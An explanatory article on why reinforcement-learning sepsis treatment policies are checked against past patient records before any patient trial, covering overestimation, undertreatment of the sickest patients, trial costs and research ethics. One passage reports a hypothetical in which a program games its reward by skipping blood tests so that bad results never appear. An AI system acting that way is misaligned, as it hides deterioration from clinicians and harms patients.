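# Why learned treatment policies are validated on past records before they are tried on patients

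## Learned treatment policies and what it means to test one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take at each step in a sequence of decisions so that the eventual outcome is as good as possible. Over the past decade, researchers have tried it on medical problems that doctors handle step by step, such as weaning patients from mechanical ventilation, managing low blood pressure in intensive care and treating sepsis. Training produces a treatment policy, a rule for choosing a treatment at each decision based on the patient's current condition.

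Training usually yields more than one such policy, and can yield dozens or hundreds of uneven quality, so someone has to find the best. The usual way is to run each policy and compare the results, which is easy when the policy plays a video game or steers a simulated robot. In medicine, running a policy means treating people with it. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that it may be "costly or even dangerous" to try several untested policies on real patients to learn which is best.

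### Sepsis as a series of decisions

Much of the research on learned treatment policies concerns sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guidelines (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. It reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. In septic shock, the more lethal form, the circulation also fails.

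Doctors support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Fluid may restore blood flow to the organs, but an excess collects in the tissues and can damage organs later. Vasopressors also carry risks. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that each treatment changes the situation in which the doctor makes the next decision, and that the consequences may appear only much later in the illness.

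Official guidance is firmest about the first few hours of treatment, but even there the evidence is weak. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours when sepsis has reduced blood flow to the organs, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid and very low for the vasopressors. If the organs still lack blood after the first 30 millilitres per kilogram, the panel accepts either liberal or restrictive use of further fluid.

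This uncertainty attracted researchers to the problem. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a learned policy for fluids and vasopressors, and argued that current practice probably harms some patients. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defended that work and listed what doctors still did not know: how much fluid an individual patient needs, which patients need vasopressors, when to start them, and how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

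### From the bedside to a formula

A learning program works from a *state*, which is a summary of the patient's condition at one moment. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) built states from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, and pooled the measurements into four-hour blocks.

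An *action* is the treatment for the next four hours. Gottesman and colleagues sorted doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of what doctors had prescribed. Combining the two gives 25 possible actions. The policy does not control antibiotics or any other care. Komorowski and colleagues call the four-hour interval "quite coarse", a compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change.

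An *episode* is one patient's recorded sequence of conditions, treatments and outcome. In the usual sepsis set-up, an episode runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, which allows at most 18 decisions. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) still follows this set-up.

The *reward* is the number that the program learns to maximize. In the sepsis work it is typically zero at every step but the last, then positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies (+1 and −1 in some studies, +100 and −100 in others). Komorowski and colleagues based the reward on survival at 90 days because they considered this to be what matters to patients. They decided against rewarding good blood pressure along the way, which would have given the program far more to learn from, because clinical trials had shown that better short-term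 readings can go together with worse long-term survival.

A *treatment policy*, written π, then assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each of the 25 actions. The way clinicians chose treatments in the recorded data is also a policy, called the *behavior policy*. It is a set of probabilities because different doctors gave similar patients different treatments.

With these pieces in place, the *policy value* has an exact definition:

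$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward that follows decision t, and T is the number of decisions in the episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum is one patient's discounted total, and 𝔼 averages it over all the patients and courses of illness that would arise if π chose the treatments.

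In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, the discount factor is 0.95, and patients average 13 time steps. Discounting over 13 steps reduces the final reward to about 51 percent of its original value. Mortality among the patients was 21 percent, so the average reward was 79 minus 21, or 58, before discounting and about 30 after it, which is the value of the doctors' own policy. A policy that saved everyone in the same number of steps would score about 51. Without discounting, a policy's value is its survival rate rescaled to run from −100 to +100.

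Testing a policy means finding out its J. Gottesman and colleagues note that this would be easy if one could treat many patients with the policy and average the outcomes. J depends on the whole policy over the whole course of illness, so a doctor who finds individual recommendations sensible has not measured it.

### Learning by trial and learning from records

Reinforcement learning developed as an *online* method. The program acts, observes what follows, adjusts its policy and acts again, usually with the newest version of the policy. It also has to explore, for instance by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one it rates best, to find out whether something else works better. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observe that much of the field's success came from games and simulated robots, where exploration is fast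 and unconstrained. Exploring on patients could mean giving someone a random dose of vasopressor, which could harm them.

*Offline reinforcement learning* avoids the experiments. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it as learning from a fixed set of records, collected once under a behavior policy that may be unknown, without adding to them. Hospitals hold many such records, so a research group can train a sepsis policy without treating any patients.

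Training a policy on past records doesn't involve patients, but testing it still may. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers on offline learning report results only after extensive tuning, in which the researchers ran their trained policies in the live environment and kept the settings that did best. The researchers rarely report how many runs this took. Jackson and colleagues therefore distinguish two settings that the literature had blurred. In the first, researchers train one policy and deploy it unchanged. In the second, they train a set of policies and choose among them after a limited number of trial runs.

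Medicine cannot take the second setting for granted. A trial run gives the result of only one episode, which depends partly on luck, so it does not reveal the policy's value, and in a hospital each episode is a patient. Early results can also be misleading. In a simulated locomotion task, Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of policies with mediocre averages but occasional very high scores. During the first round of trials, when each policy was tried once, the chance of preferring one of these mediocre policies rose as more policies were tried.

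### The missing counterfactual

Other kinds of machine learning have a standard way to choose among trained models. The developer sets aside part of the data, trains the models on the rest, and tests each one on the part set aside. If the models diagnose skin cancer from photographs, for example, the photographs set aside come with known diagnoses, so the developer can pick the model with the most correct answers without having to treat anyone.

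Treatment records contain no such answer key. Suppose that, eight hours into the illness, a candidate policy recommends little fluid and a high dose of vasopressor. The doctors actually gave a lot of fluid and no vasopressor, and the patient died. The policy's treatment might have saved the patient or brought death sooner. The record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. The outcome of the other treatment is a counterfactual, which even careful record-keeping cannot capture.

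Averaging the outcomes of the held-out patients does not test a candidate policy. Those outcomes followed from their doctors' decisions, so the average measures the behavior policy and is the same for every candidate. Scoring each candidate by how often it agrees with the doctors doesn't work either, because the candidate that copied them most faithfully would win, and the aim is to improve on them. Riachi and colleagues point out that a past treatment may have been a poor one, unlike a label in ordinary machine learning, which specifies the desired output.

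The gap between the record and what would have happened under the candidate policy widens with every decision. Once the policy departs from what the doctors did, the later entries describe a patient who has already had a different treatment and who might never have been in that condition under the policy. With 25 possible actions at each of 18 decisions, there are about 10<sup>25</sup> possible sequences of treatment, and each patient's record contains only one.

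Researchers have to estimate a candidate policy's value indirectly, from the outcomes of treatments that doctors actually gave. Methods for doing this are called off-policy evaluation (OPE).

### One set of records, many candidates

The developer has to fix several settings before training starts, and each combination leads to a different policy. This makes testing more complicated than checking whether a single policy is better than current care. Tang and Wiens varied four settings when they tested selection methods on simulated sepsis patients.

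| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Depth of the neural network | 1, 2 |
| Units per layer | Width of the network | 100, 200, 500, 1,000 |
| Learning rate | Size of each correction during training | 0.001, 0.0001 |
| Training iterations | When training stops | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |

The grid's combinations give 96 candidate policies from the same records. The choice of when to stop training shows how much these settings can matter. The network in this method estimates the total future reward for each state and treatment, and the policy picks the treatment with the highest estimate. The first iteration fits only the immediate reward, which is zero everywhere except at the final decision. Each further iteration carries information about survival or death one decision further back. A policy from the second iteration therefore reflects outcomes at most two decisions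 away, which is too short a view for an illness that may involve twenty. But longer training and larger networks raise the risk of overfitting, in which the network learns accidents of the particular records along with the real effects of treatment. The records do not show where the right balance lies.

How researchers summarize the patient matters at least as much. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a sepsis policy. They then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. On average, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original in 26 percent of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 percent. Riachi and colleagues report that the AI Clinician's developers learned a policy for each of 500 different clusterings and used an estimate of policy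 value to pick one.

Newer techniques add more settings. Pei and colleagues use a language model, trained on doctors' choices, to propose several treatments for a sepsis patient, and a separate network to choose among them. The number of proposals is one such setting, and it determines how far the policy can depart from what doctors do.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that these choices often affect results more than chance does. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies on 114 fixed data sets from robotics, navigation, video games and other control tasks. The settings caused more variation than the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts each run, in 92 percent of the pairings of algorithm and data set. Among the best quarter of settings, the two effects were about equal, which means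 that much of the variation comes from worse settings that a developer could avoid, given a way to recognize them.

Omi and colleagues ran every policy in its simulator for 100 episodes, about 16 million episodes in all. If each episode were a patient, that would be about a third of the world's sepsis cases in a year. By the usual conventions for clinical trials (5 percent significance, 80 percent power), it takes about 2,700 patients per policy to tell a survival rate of 82 percent from one of 79 percent. Even a comparison of just 96 candidates would therefore need roughly 260,000 patients, nearly all of them treated under policies that would then be rejected.

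## How an untested policy can harm patients

Running dozens of policies on patients is risky because the losing ones may be less safe than ordinary care. A program that learns from records by searching for the highest estimated reward tends to choose treatments whose reward it has overestimated, so a patient could be given a dose based on that error.

### Why rarely used treatments can look best

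Many of the sepsis policies choose treatments by their estimated total future reward, written Q(s, a) for treatment a given to a patient in state s. The program goes through the records many times and moves each estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the patient's next state and γ is the discount factor. The maximum reflects the assumption that, in the next state, the policy will choose the treatment with the highest estimate.

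That maximum causes trouble because the estimates contain errors. Even if each estimate Q̂ is right on average, the highest of them tends to be too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \ge \max_a Q(s,a)$$

In an invented example, 30 percent of a certain group of patients die whichever treatment they get. Doctors gave the usual treatment to 1,000 of them and each of five unusual treatments to 10 others. The recorded mortality for the usual treatment will very probably be between 27 and 33 percent. For each unusual treatment, there is a 15 percent chance that at most one of the ten patients died, a recorded mortality of 10 percent or less. The chance that at least one of the five looks this good is 55 percent, and a program that picks the best-looking treatment will then recommend an unusual treatment for the whole group. A treatment that is actually worse can also look better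 by chance. If 40 percent of patients die on a treatment, there is still about a 5 percent chance that the records show at most one death in ten.

Each update uses the highest estimate from the next state, so an overestimate at the last decision spreads back through the earlier decisions.

If no doctor ever gave a treatment to a particular kind of patient, the records contain no deaths to count. A neural network instead estimates the outcome by extrapolating from other patients and treatments. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues showing that offline programs, which learn only from existing records, can overestimate the reward for unseen combinations of state and treatment even when an optimal policy produced the records. An online program would try the treatment, observe the poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline program never gets that result. In *Position*,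 a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) call this a primary challenge of learning from fixed records.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), a survey, describes an early sepsis project by Raghu and colleagues in which the network often overestimated Q, the value of a treatment, and produced poor policies as a result. Raghu and colleagues switched to double Q-learning, in which one network picks the treatment and another estimates its value, so a chance overestimate by one network is less likely to affect both steps. This helps with chance errors, but it cannot help much with a treatment missing from the records, because both networks' estimates are then guesses based on the same data.

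Such errors can be absurdly large. Gottesman and colleagues used a model fitted to the records to estimate the value of their learned sepsis policy. The estimate was about 70, on a scale where saving every patient is worth about 51. To reach 70, the policy would have to save everyone and get them out of intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

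Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to records of sepsis patients and found that the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse failure, so these were the patients most likely to die. A doctor who followed the advice would have held back fluids and vasopressors from people whose circulation was failing.

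The recommendation makes little clinical sense, but Gottesman and colleagues could explain how the algorithm arrived at it. Nearly all patients with very high scores had received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway because they were so ill. The records therefore linked aggressive treatment in these states to a low average reward. They included no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had no data showing that minimal treatment should have an even lower value.

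A policy can choose an untried treatment even when the network's estimate of its value is low. As a rough example, if the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a treatment after which 80 percent of patients die has a value of −60, ignoring discounting. The policy will then prefer an untried alternative if the network estimates its value at anything above −60. The network may well extrapolate from milder cases, in which patients got little treatment because they were less ill and mostly survived, a form of confounding. Its estimate would then probably be above −60.

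Raghu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own policy and attributed it to the small number of severe cases in the data. Riachi and colleagues also point to the reward, which penalized high SOFA scores and increases in them, so rewards were low for the sickest patients however well their doctors treated them. But these penalties cannot fully explain the pattern, because Gottesman and colleagues rewarded only survival and still saw it.

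In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with a third reward. They trained policies on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients and rewarded each fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the maximum doses of both fluid and vasopressor, but the learned policies rarely did. Among less sick patients, those with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. Both errors involve treatments that doctors seldom chose for such patients. The pattern appeared with three different rewards, which suggests that its main source is the gap in the records.

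### Errors that lead to further errors

A single bad recommendation in a long illness might do limited harm if the next one corrected it. Learned policies are poorly suited to making such corrections because their estimates are most accurate for the conditions that doctors' choices tended to produce, which make up most of the records. Riachi and colleagues note that the program fits its estimates to the patients seen under the doctors' policy, while the learned policy would produce a different mix of patients.

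Suppose the policy withholds fluid from a patient whom any doctor would have treated. Four hours later the patient may have very low blood pressure and still be untreated, a state that rarely occurs in the data. The policy's estimates are less accurate for rare states, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong and may take the patient even further from anything on record.

The length of the illness makes a large difference. Say, as another invention, that each decision has a 1 percent chance of taking the patient out of familiar territory, and that there is no way back. Over 18 decisions, an average of about 1.5 would fall in unfamiliar territory. Over 72 decisions the average would be about 20. Four times as many decisions would lead to almost fourteen times as many blind ones. Lu and colleagues divided the first 72 hours of intensive care into one-hour blocks, which allows about 72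 decisions, whereas the usual four-hour blocks allow 18. (Shorter blocks also let a policy react sooner to a change in the patient, so they are not simply worse.)

A doctor can prevent harm by refusing a policy's recommendation. But if doctors in a trial overrule the policy whenever its recommendations look odd, the trial measures the combined value of the policy and the doctors.

### What the reward and the set-up leave out

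A program can also estimate everything correctly and still harm patients if its reward leaves out something that matters. A reward for survival at 90 days gives the same score to a patient who goes home well and to one who will need dialysis for life. If two treatments save equally many patients but one causes more kidney failure, the program will rate them equally.

Riachi and colleagues describe a worse possibility. If a program also decided which tests to order, and its reward fell whenever a result was bad, it could raise its score by ordering fewer tests. It might skip regular blood tests, for example, and so avoid results showing that an infection was getting worse. The case is hypothetical, and the sepsis policies do not order tests, but it shows why a program that makes more kinds of decisions needs a more carefully designed reward.

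A learned policy can also mislead when it has too few treatments to choose from. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program to decide only when to intubate patients (put a breathing tube into the airway). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the available treatments, the excess recommendations disappeared.

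Lu and colleagues found that leaving past treatments out of the description of the patient had a similar effect. Vasopressors can damage the heart and blood vessels over time, and too much fluid can flood the lungs, so a further dose is more dangerous for a patient who has already had a lot. Doctors know what they have given and hold back accordingly. A program given only current measurements cannot tell these patients from others, so it underestimates the danger of further treatment. When Lu and colleagues removed past treatments from the description, the policy recommended vasopressors at every time point for every patient. They call treatment at every step "an obviously harmful strategy". They reviewed three earlier sepsis projects that used this family of methods, and all three had left out treatment history.

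### The same records, very different advice

Lu and colleagues made that change as part of a wider test. They began with a baseline design assembled from published sepsis work, altered one reasonable-looking choice at a time, and compared how often the resulting policies recommended each of the 25 dose combinations.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out past treatments | Vasopressors at every time point, and far more high doses of both treatments |
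| Four-hour blocks instead of one-hour | Vasopressors 40 percent more often, fluid alone 34 percent less often |
| Reward long-term outcomes | More high fluid doses; under one version, the maximum fluid dose 40 percent of the time |
| Another network to summarize the patient's history | Fluids much more often |
| Another random seed | Similar use of fluid, widely varying use of vasopressors |

Experts can debate some of these choices on medical grounds, but Lu and colleagues saw no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either of the two summarizing networks, which are closely related and perform about equally well on many tasks. The random seed is arbitrary by design. Policies trained from different seeds used vasopressors differently but had similar estimated values, so the estimates were no use in deciding which policy to trust.

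Lu and colleagues compared recommendations but could not know how patients would have fared. Two policies that give different advice can be equally good if the treatments matter less than researchers hope. That is quite possible for moderate differences in fluid, since the international guidelines accept both liberal and restrictive use after the first hours. It is much less plausible when one policy gives every patient a vasopressor all the time. So policies trained on the same records may well have similar scores even though some are far more dangerous than others.

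Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis data set and found that the ranking of learning methods changed with the reward and the evaluation method. Under some combinations of the two, a policy that chose treatments at random scored higher than the learned policies.

### Plausible rules that killed patients

Doctors would refuse to leave a patient in shock untreated, so a policy's crudest errors might never reach anyone. Harmful advice that looks sensible is more dangerous, because doctors may follow it. This has happened in medicine with rules devised by experts, which many doctors followed until large trials tested them.

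The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats starting in the lower chambers of the heart. People who have had a heart attack often have these beats, and those with more of them are more likely to die, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs to see whether the extra beats stopped, which was how doctors judged whether the treatment worked. The beats stopped in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those 1,727 entered the randomized comparison with a placebo.

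*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes the data that the trial's safety board reviewed in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the trial's drugs, had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Both drugs were already on the market, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

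According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), the drug companies' past records on more than 3,000 patients treated with encainide or flecainide contained no indication of the danger. A randomized trial with about 730 patients in each group revealed it.

Tight control of blood sugar had better evidence behind it. Blood sugar often rises in critically ill patients, and those with very high levels die more often. In 2001 a randomized trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive-care unit reported that keeping blood sugar in the normal range with insulin cut deaths in intensive care from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Professional bodies then recommended the practice widely.

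*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported a much larger test, known as NICE-SUGAR. The researchers randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a blood sugar target of 81 to 108 milligrams per deciliter or to a target of 180 or less. A computerized algorithm guided insulin treatment in both groups, so each group followed a treatment policy in the sense used for sepsis, a rule applied again at each measurement. The tight policy lowered average blood sugar as intended, to 115, compared with 144 in the other group. But by day 90, 829 of 3,010 patients in the tight-control group had died (27.5 percent), against 751 of 3,012 in the conventional group (24.9 percent), or one extra death for every 38 patients. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8 percent of the tight-control group and 0.5 percent of the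 other, but Finfer and colleagues could not say whether this caused the deaths.

The case closest to the sepsis policies concerns fluid. When a severe infection reduces blood flow to the organs, doctors in well-equipped hospitals quickly give a large volume of fluid, called a bolus. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* traces the recommendation for children largely to expert opinion based on two series of cases from a single hospital. *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection* (Maitland and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of the practice, called FEAST, at six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The children had a severe illness with fever, signs of poor blood flow, and either impaired consciousness or difficulty breathing. The trial randomly assigned those without severely low blood pressure to receive a bolus of salt solution, a bolus of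 albumin (a blood protein) solution, or no bolus.

FEAST enrolled 3,141 children in this comparison. Maitland and colleagues report that 10.5 percent of the children given salt solution died within 48 hours, as did 10.6 percent of those given albumin and 7.3 percent of those given no bolus. At four weeks the figures were 12.0, 12.2 and 8.7 percent. If the children given a bolus had died at the same rate as those given none, about 68 fewer would have died in the first two days.

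*Fluids in sepsis*, a review, attributes the excess deaths to collapse of the circulation, which the fluid was meant to prevent. The deaths did not come from the complications that doctors associate with too much fluid, such as water in the lungs or swelling of the brain. A reward that penalized only those complications would have missed most of the harm.

Researchers still dispute how far FEAST applies elsewhere. The hospitals had no intensive care, more than half the children had malaria, and the trial excluded children with diarrheal illness, who often need fluid. But the harm appeared at every site and in every subgroup, and *Fluids in sepsis* describes a later trial with a similar result in adults with septic shock. In that trial, Andrews and colleagues compared usual care with a protocol of aggressive fluids, vasopressors and blood transfusions. Patients on the protocol received a median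 of 3.5 liters of fluid in the first six hours, compared with 2 liters for patients in usual care. The death rate was 48.1 percent on the protocol and 33 percent in usual care.

These cases are famous because the results were bad, so they do not show how often a plausible rule kills patients. Many trials find no difference, and some find a benefit. The cases do show that a rule can harm patients despite expert approval, a sound physiological argument, improved readings and even an encouraging earlier trial.

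### Harm that arrives too late to notice

The trials suggest that doctors following a bad policy would not soon notice the harm and stop. In intensive care many patients die under any treatment, so extra deaths do not stand out. If 30 in 100 patients would have died anyway and the policy raises the number to 33, a doctor who has treated 100 patients under it would see nothing unusual, because chance alone often moves the count by four or five.

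Deaths can also come late. In NICE-SUGAR the tight-control group had 43 more deaths than the other group by day 28 and 78 more by day 90. The difference at day 28 (22.3 against 20.8 percent) was small enough to be due to chance, so a trial that stopped counting then would have missed the harm. Even in FEAST, where the deaths came quickly, the harm was not clear in the early hours. *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children* found that the risk of death peaked half an hour after children entered the trial, at about the same level with and without a bolus, and then fell more slowly in those who had received the fluid.

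### What it would cost to test 96 policies on patients

An invented trial gives an idea of the toll. Suppose that 30 percent of sepsis patients die under current care, and that a research group has 96 candidate policies and hopes to find one that lowers mortality to 25 percent. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm, at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

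With p<sub>1</sub> = 0.30 and p<sub>2</sub> = 0.25, n is about 1,250. A smaller improvement would require more patients because the difference is squared in the denominator. Testing 96 candidates would require 120,000 patients, plus 1,250 under current care for comparison.

If the average candidate policy raised mortality by three percentage points, 39,600 of the 120,000 patients would die, compared with 36,000 under current care. The search for the best policy would therefore cause about 3,600 additional deaths.

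The three points are an assumption, since nobody has measured the average effect of untested sepsis policies. The figure is close to the harm found in NICE-SUGAR (2.6 points) and FEAST (3.3 points), but those trials are well known because they found harm, so they may overstate what is typical. If the average candidate were only one point worse than current care, there would be 1,200 additional deaths.

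However, 1,250 patients per arm is too few to compare 96 policies reliably. If all 96 had a true mortality of 33 percent, the lowest observed rate would probably still be about 30 percent by chance, so that policy would look as good as current care. A stricter significance level that allows for 96 comparisons would require almost 3,000 patients per arm. The whole trial would then need about 280,000 patients, and about 8,500 extra people would die.

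A policy that lowered mortality by five percentage points would make up for the search's 3,600 deaths after treating 72,000 patients, a small fraction of the world's cases in a year. But nobody knows beforehand whether the 96 candidates include such a policy. Some patients would also die for the benefit of others, which the rules on consent and equipoise (real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better) do not permit just because the search might save more lives overall. And most of the deaths would be unnecessary if researchers could discard the worst candidates without trying them on patients.

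### Stopping early and shifting patients

No real trial would run 96 arms to the end regardless of the results. An independent committee reviews the deaths at planned intervals and can recommend stopping. It usually requires strong evidence, because each extra look increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. The NICE-SUGAR committee used a difference of three standard errors as its guide, where the standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone.

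Such a rule works well against disastrous policies. Suppose again that current care has a mortality of 30 percent. If a policy has 50 percent mortality, the gap would typically reach three standard errors after about 100 patients in each group. At 40 percent mortality, this would take about 400 patients in each group. At 33 percent, it would take about 4,300, more than three times the number in each group of the invented trial. That trial would therefore usually run to the end if it tested the average candidate.

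NICE-SUGAR had the same difficulty. The committee looked at the data when 1,500 and then 4,000 patients had completed 90 days. With that many patients, three standard errors came to about 7 and then 4 percentage points. The true harm was probably smaller than either, and the trial enrolled its full number. FEAST did stop early, at the fifth review, with data from 2,995 children, but it had enrolled 3,141 of a planned 3,600 when recruitment ended. About 300 of the remaining children would have received a bolus, and at the observed rates stopping saved about ten of them.

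Researchers can save more lives by dropping any policy that fails to show promise, without waiting for proof of harm. If the invented trial dropped every policy that was not ahead of current care after 400 patients per arm, it would eliminate about four in five of the candidates with 33 percent mortality at that point. The trial would need about 53,000 patients instead of 120,000, and the extra deaths would fall from 3,600 to about 1,600. However, a policy that really does lower mortality to 25 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of being dropped.

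A trial with adaptive allocation begins by assigning patients equally among the policies, then sends more of each new group to the policies with the fewest deaths so far. Fewer patients are then treated under bad policies, but early luck matters more, because a policy with a few unlucky deaths at the start gets fewer patients who could show that it is better than it looked.

All these methods depend on knowing who has died, and that takes time. The trial would have to enroll about 82 patients a day to reach 120,000 in four years. If the outcome is survival at 90 days, about 7,400 patients would have started treatment before any stopping rule or allocation rule had an outcome to use. At three extra deaths per hundred, about 220 of them would die because of the policies.

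The trial could pause after each round until the results arrive, which prevents the deaths that occur between enrollment and results. But halving the number of policies each round takes seven rounds to get from 96 to one, so the waiting alone would add about 21 months.

An allocation rule can instead use an outcome that appears sooner. Deaths within 48 hours would have been enough to detect the harm in FEAST, but deaths within 28 days were not enough in NICE-SUGAR. Laboratory values and other readings are available even sooner, but they can lead the rule to favor the more harmful treatment. In CAST, a rule that favored the treatment with fewer extra heartbeats would have put more patients on encainide and flecainide.

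## When research ethics allows a policy to be tried on patients

Stopping rules and adaptive allocation limit harm once a trial is under way. Whether the trial should start at all is a question of research ethics, and for a learned treatment policy the answer depends largely on what its developers have found out beforehand.

### The argument for checking policies first

The ethical case against trying unchecked policies on patients has three premises:

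1. No participant should receive care that experts have reason to think inferior.
2. A policy that nobody has checked gives experts no grounds for real uncertainty about whether it is as good as current care.
3. Researchers must remove the risks that existing data could reveal before they expose anyone to them.

If all three hold, a research group may not put 96 unchecked candidates into a trial to see which does best, but it may put in one that has passed a check against the records, provided the trial meets the other conditions for research on people.

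The first premise leads to the requirement of equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, the bioethicist Freedman (1987) pointed out that this requirement would rule out most trials if it applied to each doctor's private opinion. Researchers usually start a trial because the new treatment looks promising, so they favor it before enrolling anyone, and each result moves them further from equipoise. Freedman proposed a more robust standard, *clinical equipoise*, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment. A doctor who favors one treatment can then take part, as long as competent colleagues favor the other.

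Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial. Clinical equipoise must exist at the start, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle the dispute. Both conditions would be hard to meet in a trial of 96 unchecked policies. Equipoise must hold between all the arms of a trial, and investigators must drop any arm they know to be inferior, so experts would have to be undecided about all 96 policies. And a trial with 1,250 patients per policy would settle little, because its results could not reliably distinguish the best policy from one that did well by chance.

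Freedman used equipoise to mean a disagreement in which each side has evidence that the other recognizes, so someone must have a reason to think the new treatment may be better. An unchecked policy does not meet this standard just because nobody knows whether it is better or worse than current care. Freedman gave the example of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy that had enthusiastic supporters but none among expert clinicians. A trial of it would therefore be unethical, even under political pressure to run one.

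A newly trained policy is not discredited in that way, but the thousands of patient records its developers could cite in its favor support its rivals equally well. Lu and colleagues changed only the random seed and got policies with similar estimated values but different advice, so coming from real records is little reason to trust one policy over another. Experts also know that such policies tend to undertreat the sickest patients, which is a reason to expect some of them to be worse than usual care.

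The third premise goes back at least to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 and which still underlies American rules on research with people. Its principle of beneficence requires researchers to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. They should impose only the risks that the study requires, and should first ask whether they need human subjects at all. They do not need them to answer a question such as which of 96 policies withholds treatment from patients in shock.

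The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international code for doctors who do research, also requires that research on people rest on a thorough knowledge of the scientific literature and other relevant information, and on adequate laboratory work. Doctors may enroll their own patients only if they have good reason to believe that taking part will not harm the patients' health. The Declaration does not mention learned policies, but hospital records are plainly relevant information about a policy learned from such records.

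Research on stored records has its own ethical conditions. If researchers cannot practicably get consent for a new use of the data, an ethics committee must approve that use. The main danger is to privacy, because testing a bad policy on stored data does not put patients' lives at risk.

### Prior evidence in American law

Software that recommends doses can count as a medical device in the United States, although the law exempts some programs whose reasoning a doctor can review independently. If the software does count, the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980) sets the federal rules for studying it. As of July 2026, these rules still treat a device as a *significant risk* if it is substantially important in treating disease and could seriously harm a patient. A policy that sets vasopressor doses in septic shock would almost certainly meet that definition.

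The sponsor of such a study must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get approval from an institutional review board, the American term for a research ethics committee. The application must report all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory testing, and the report must be "comprehensive and adequate to justify the proposed investigation". It must include unfavorable findings, whether published or not, and any unpublished information the sponsor could reasonably obtain. The sponsor must also analyze every added risk to the patients and explain how the study will minimize it.

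The FDA can refuse permission if it has reason to believe the benefits and the knowledge gained do not outweigh the risks. It can also refuse if the study is scientifically unsound or if it has reason to think the device does not work.

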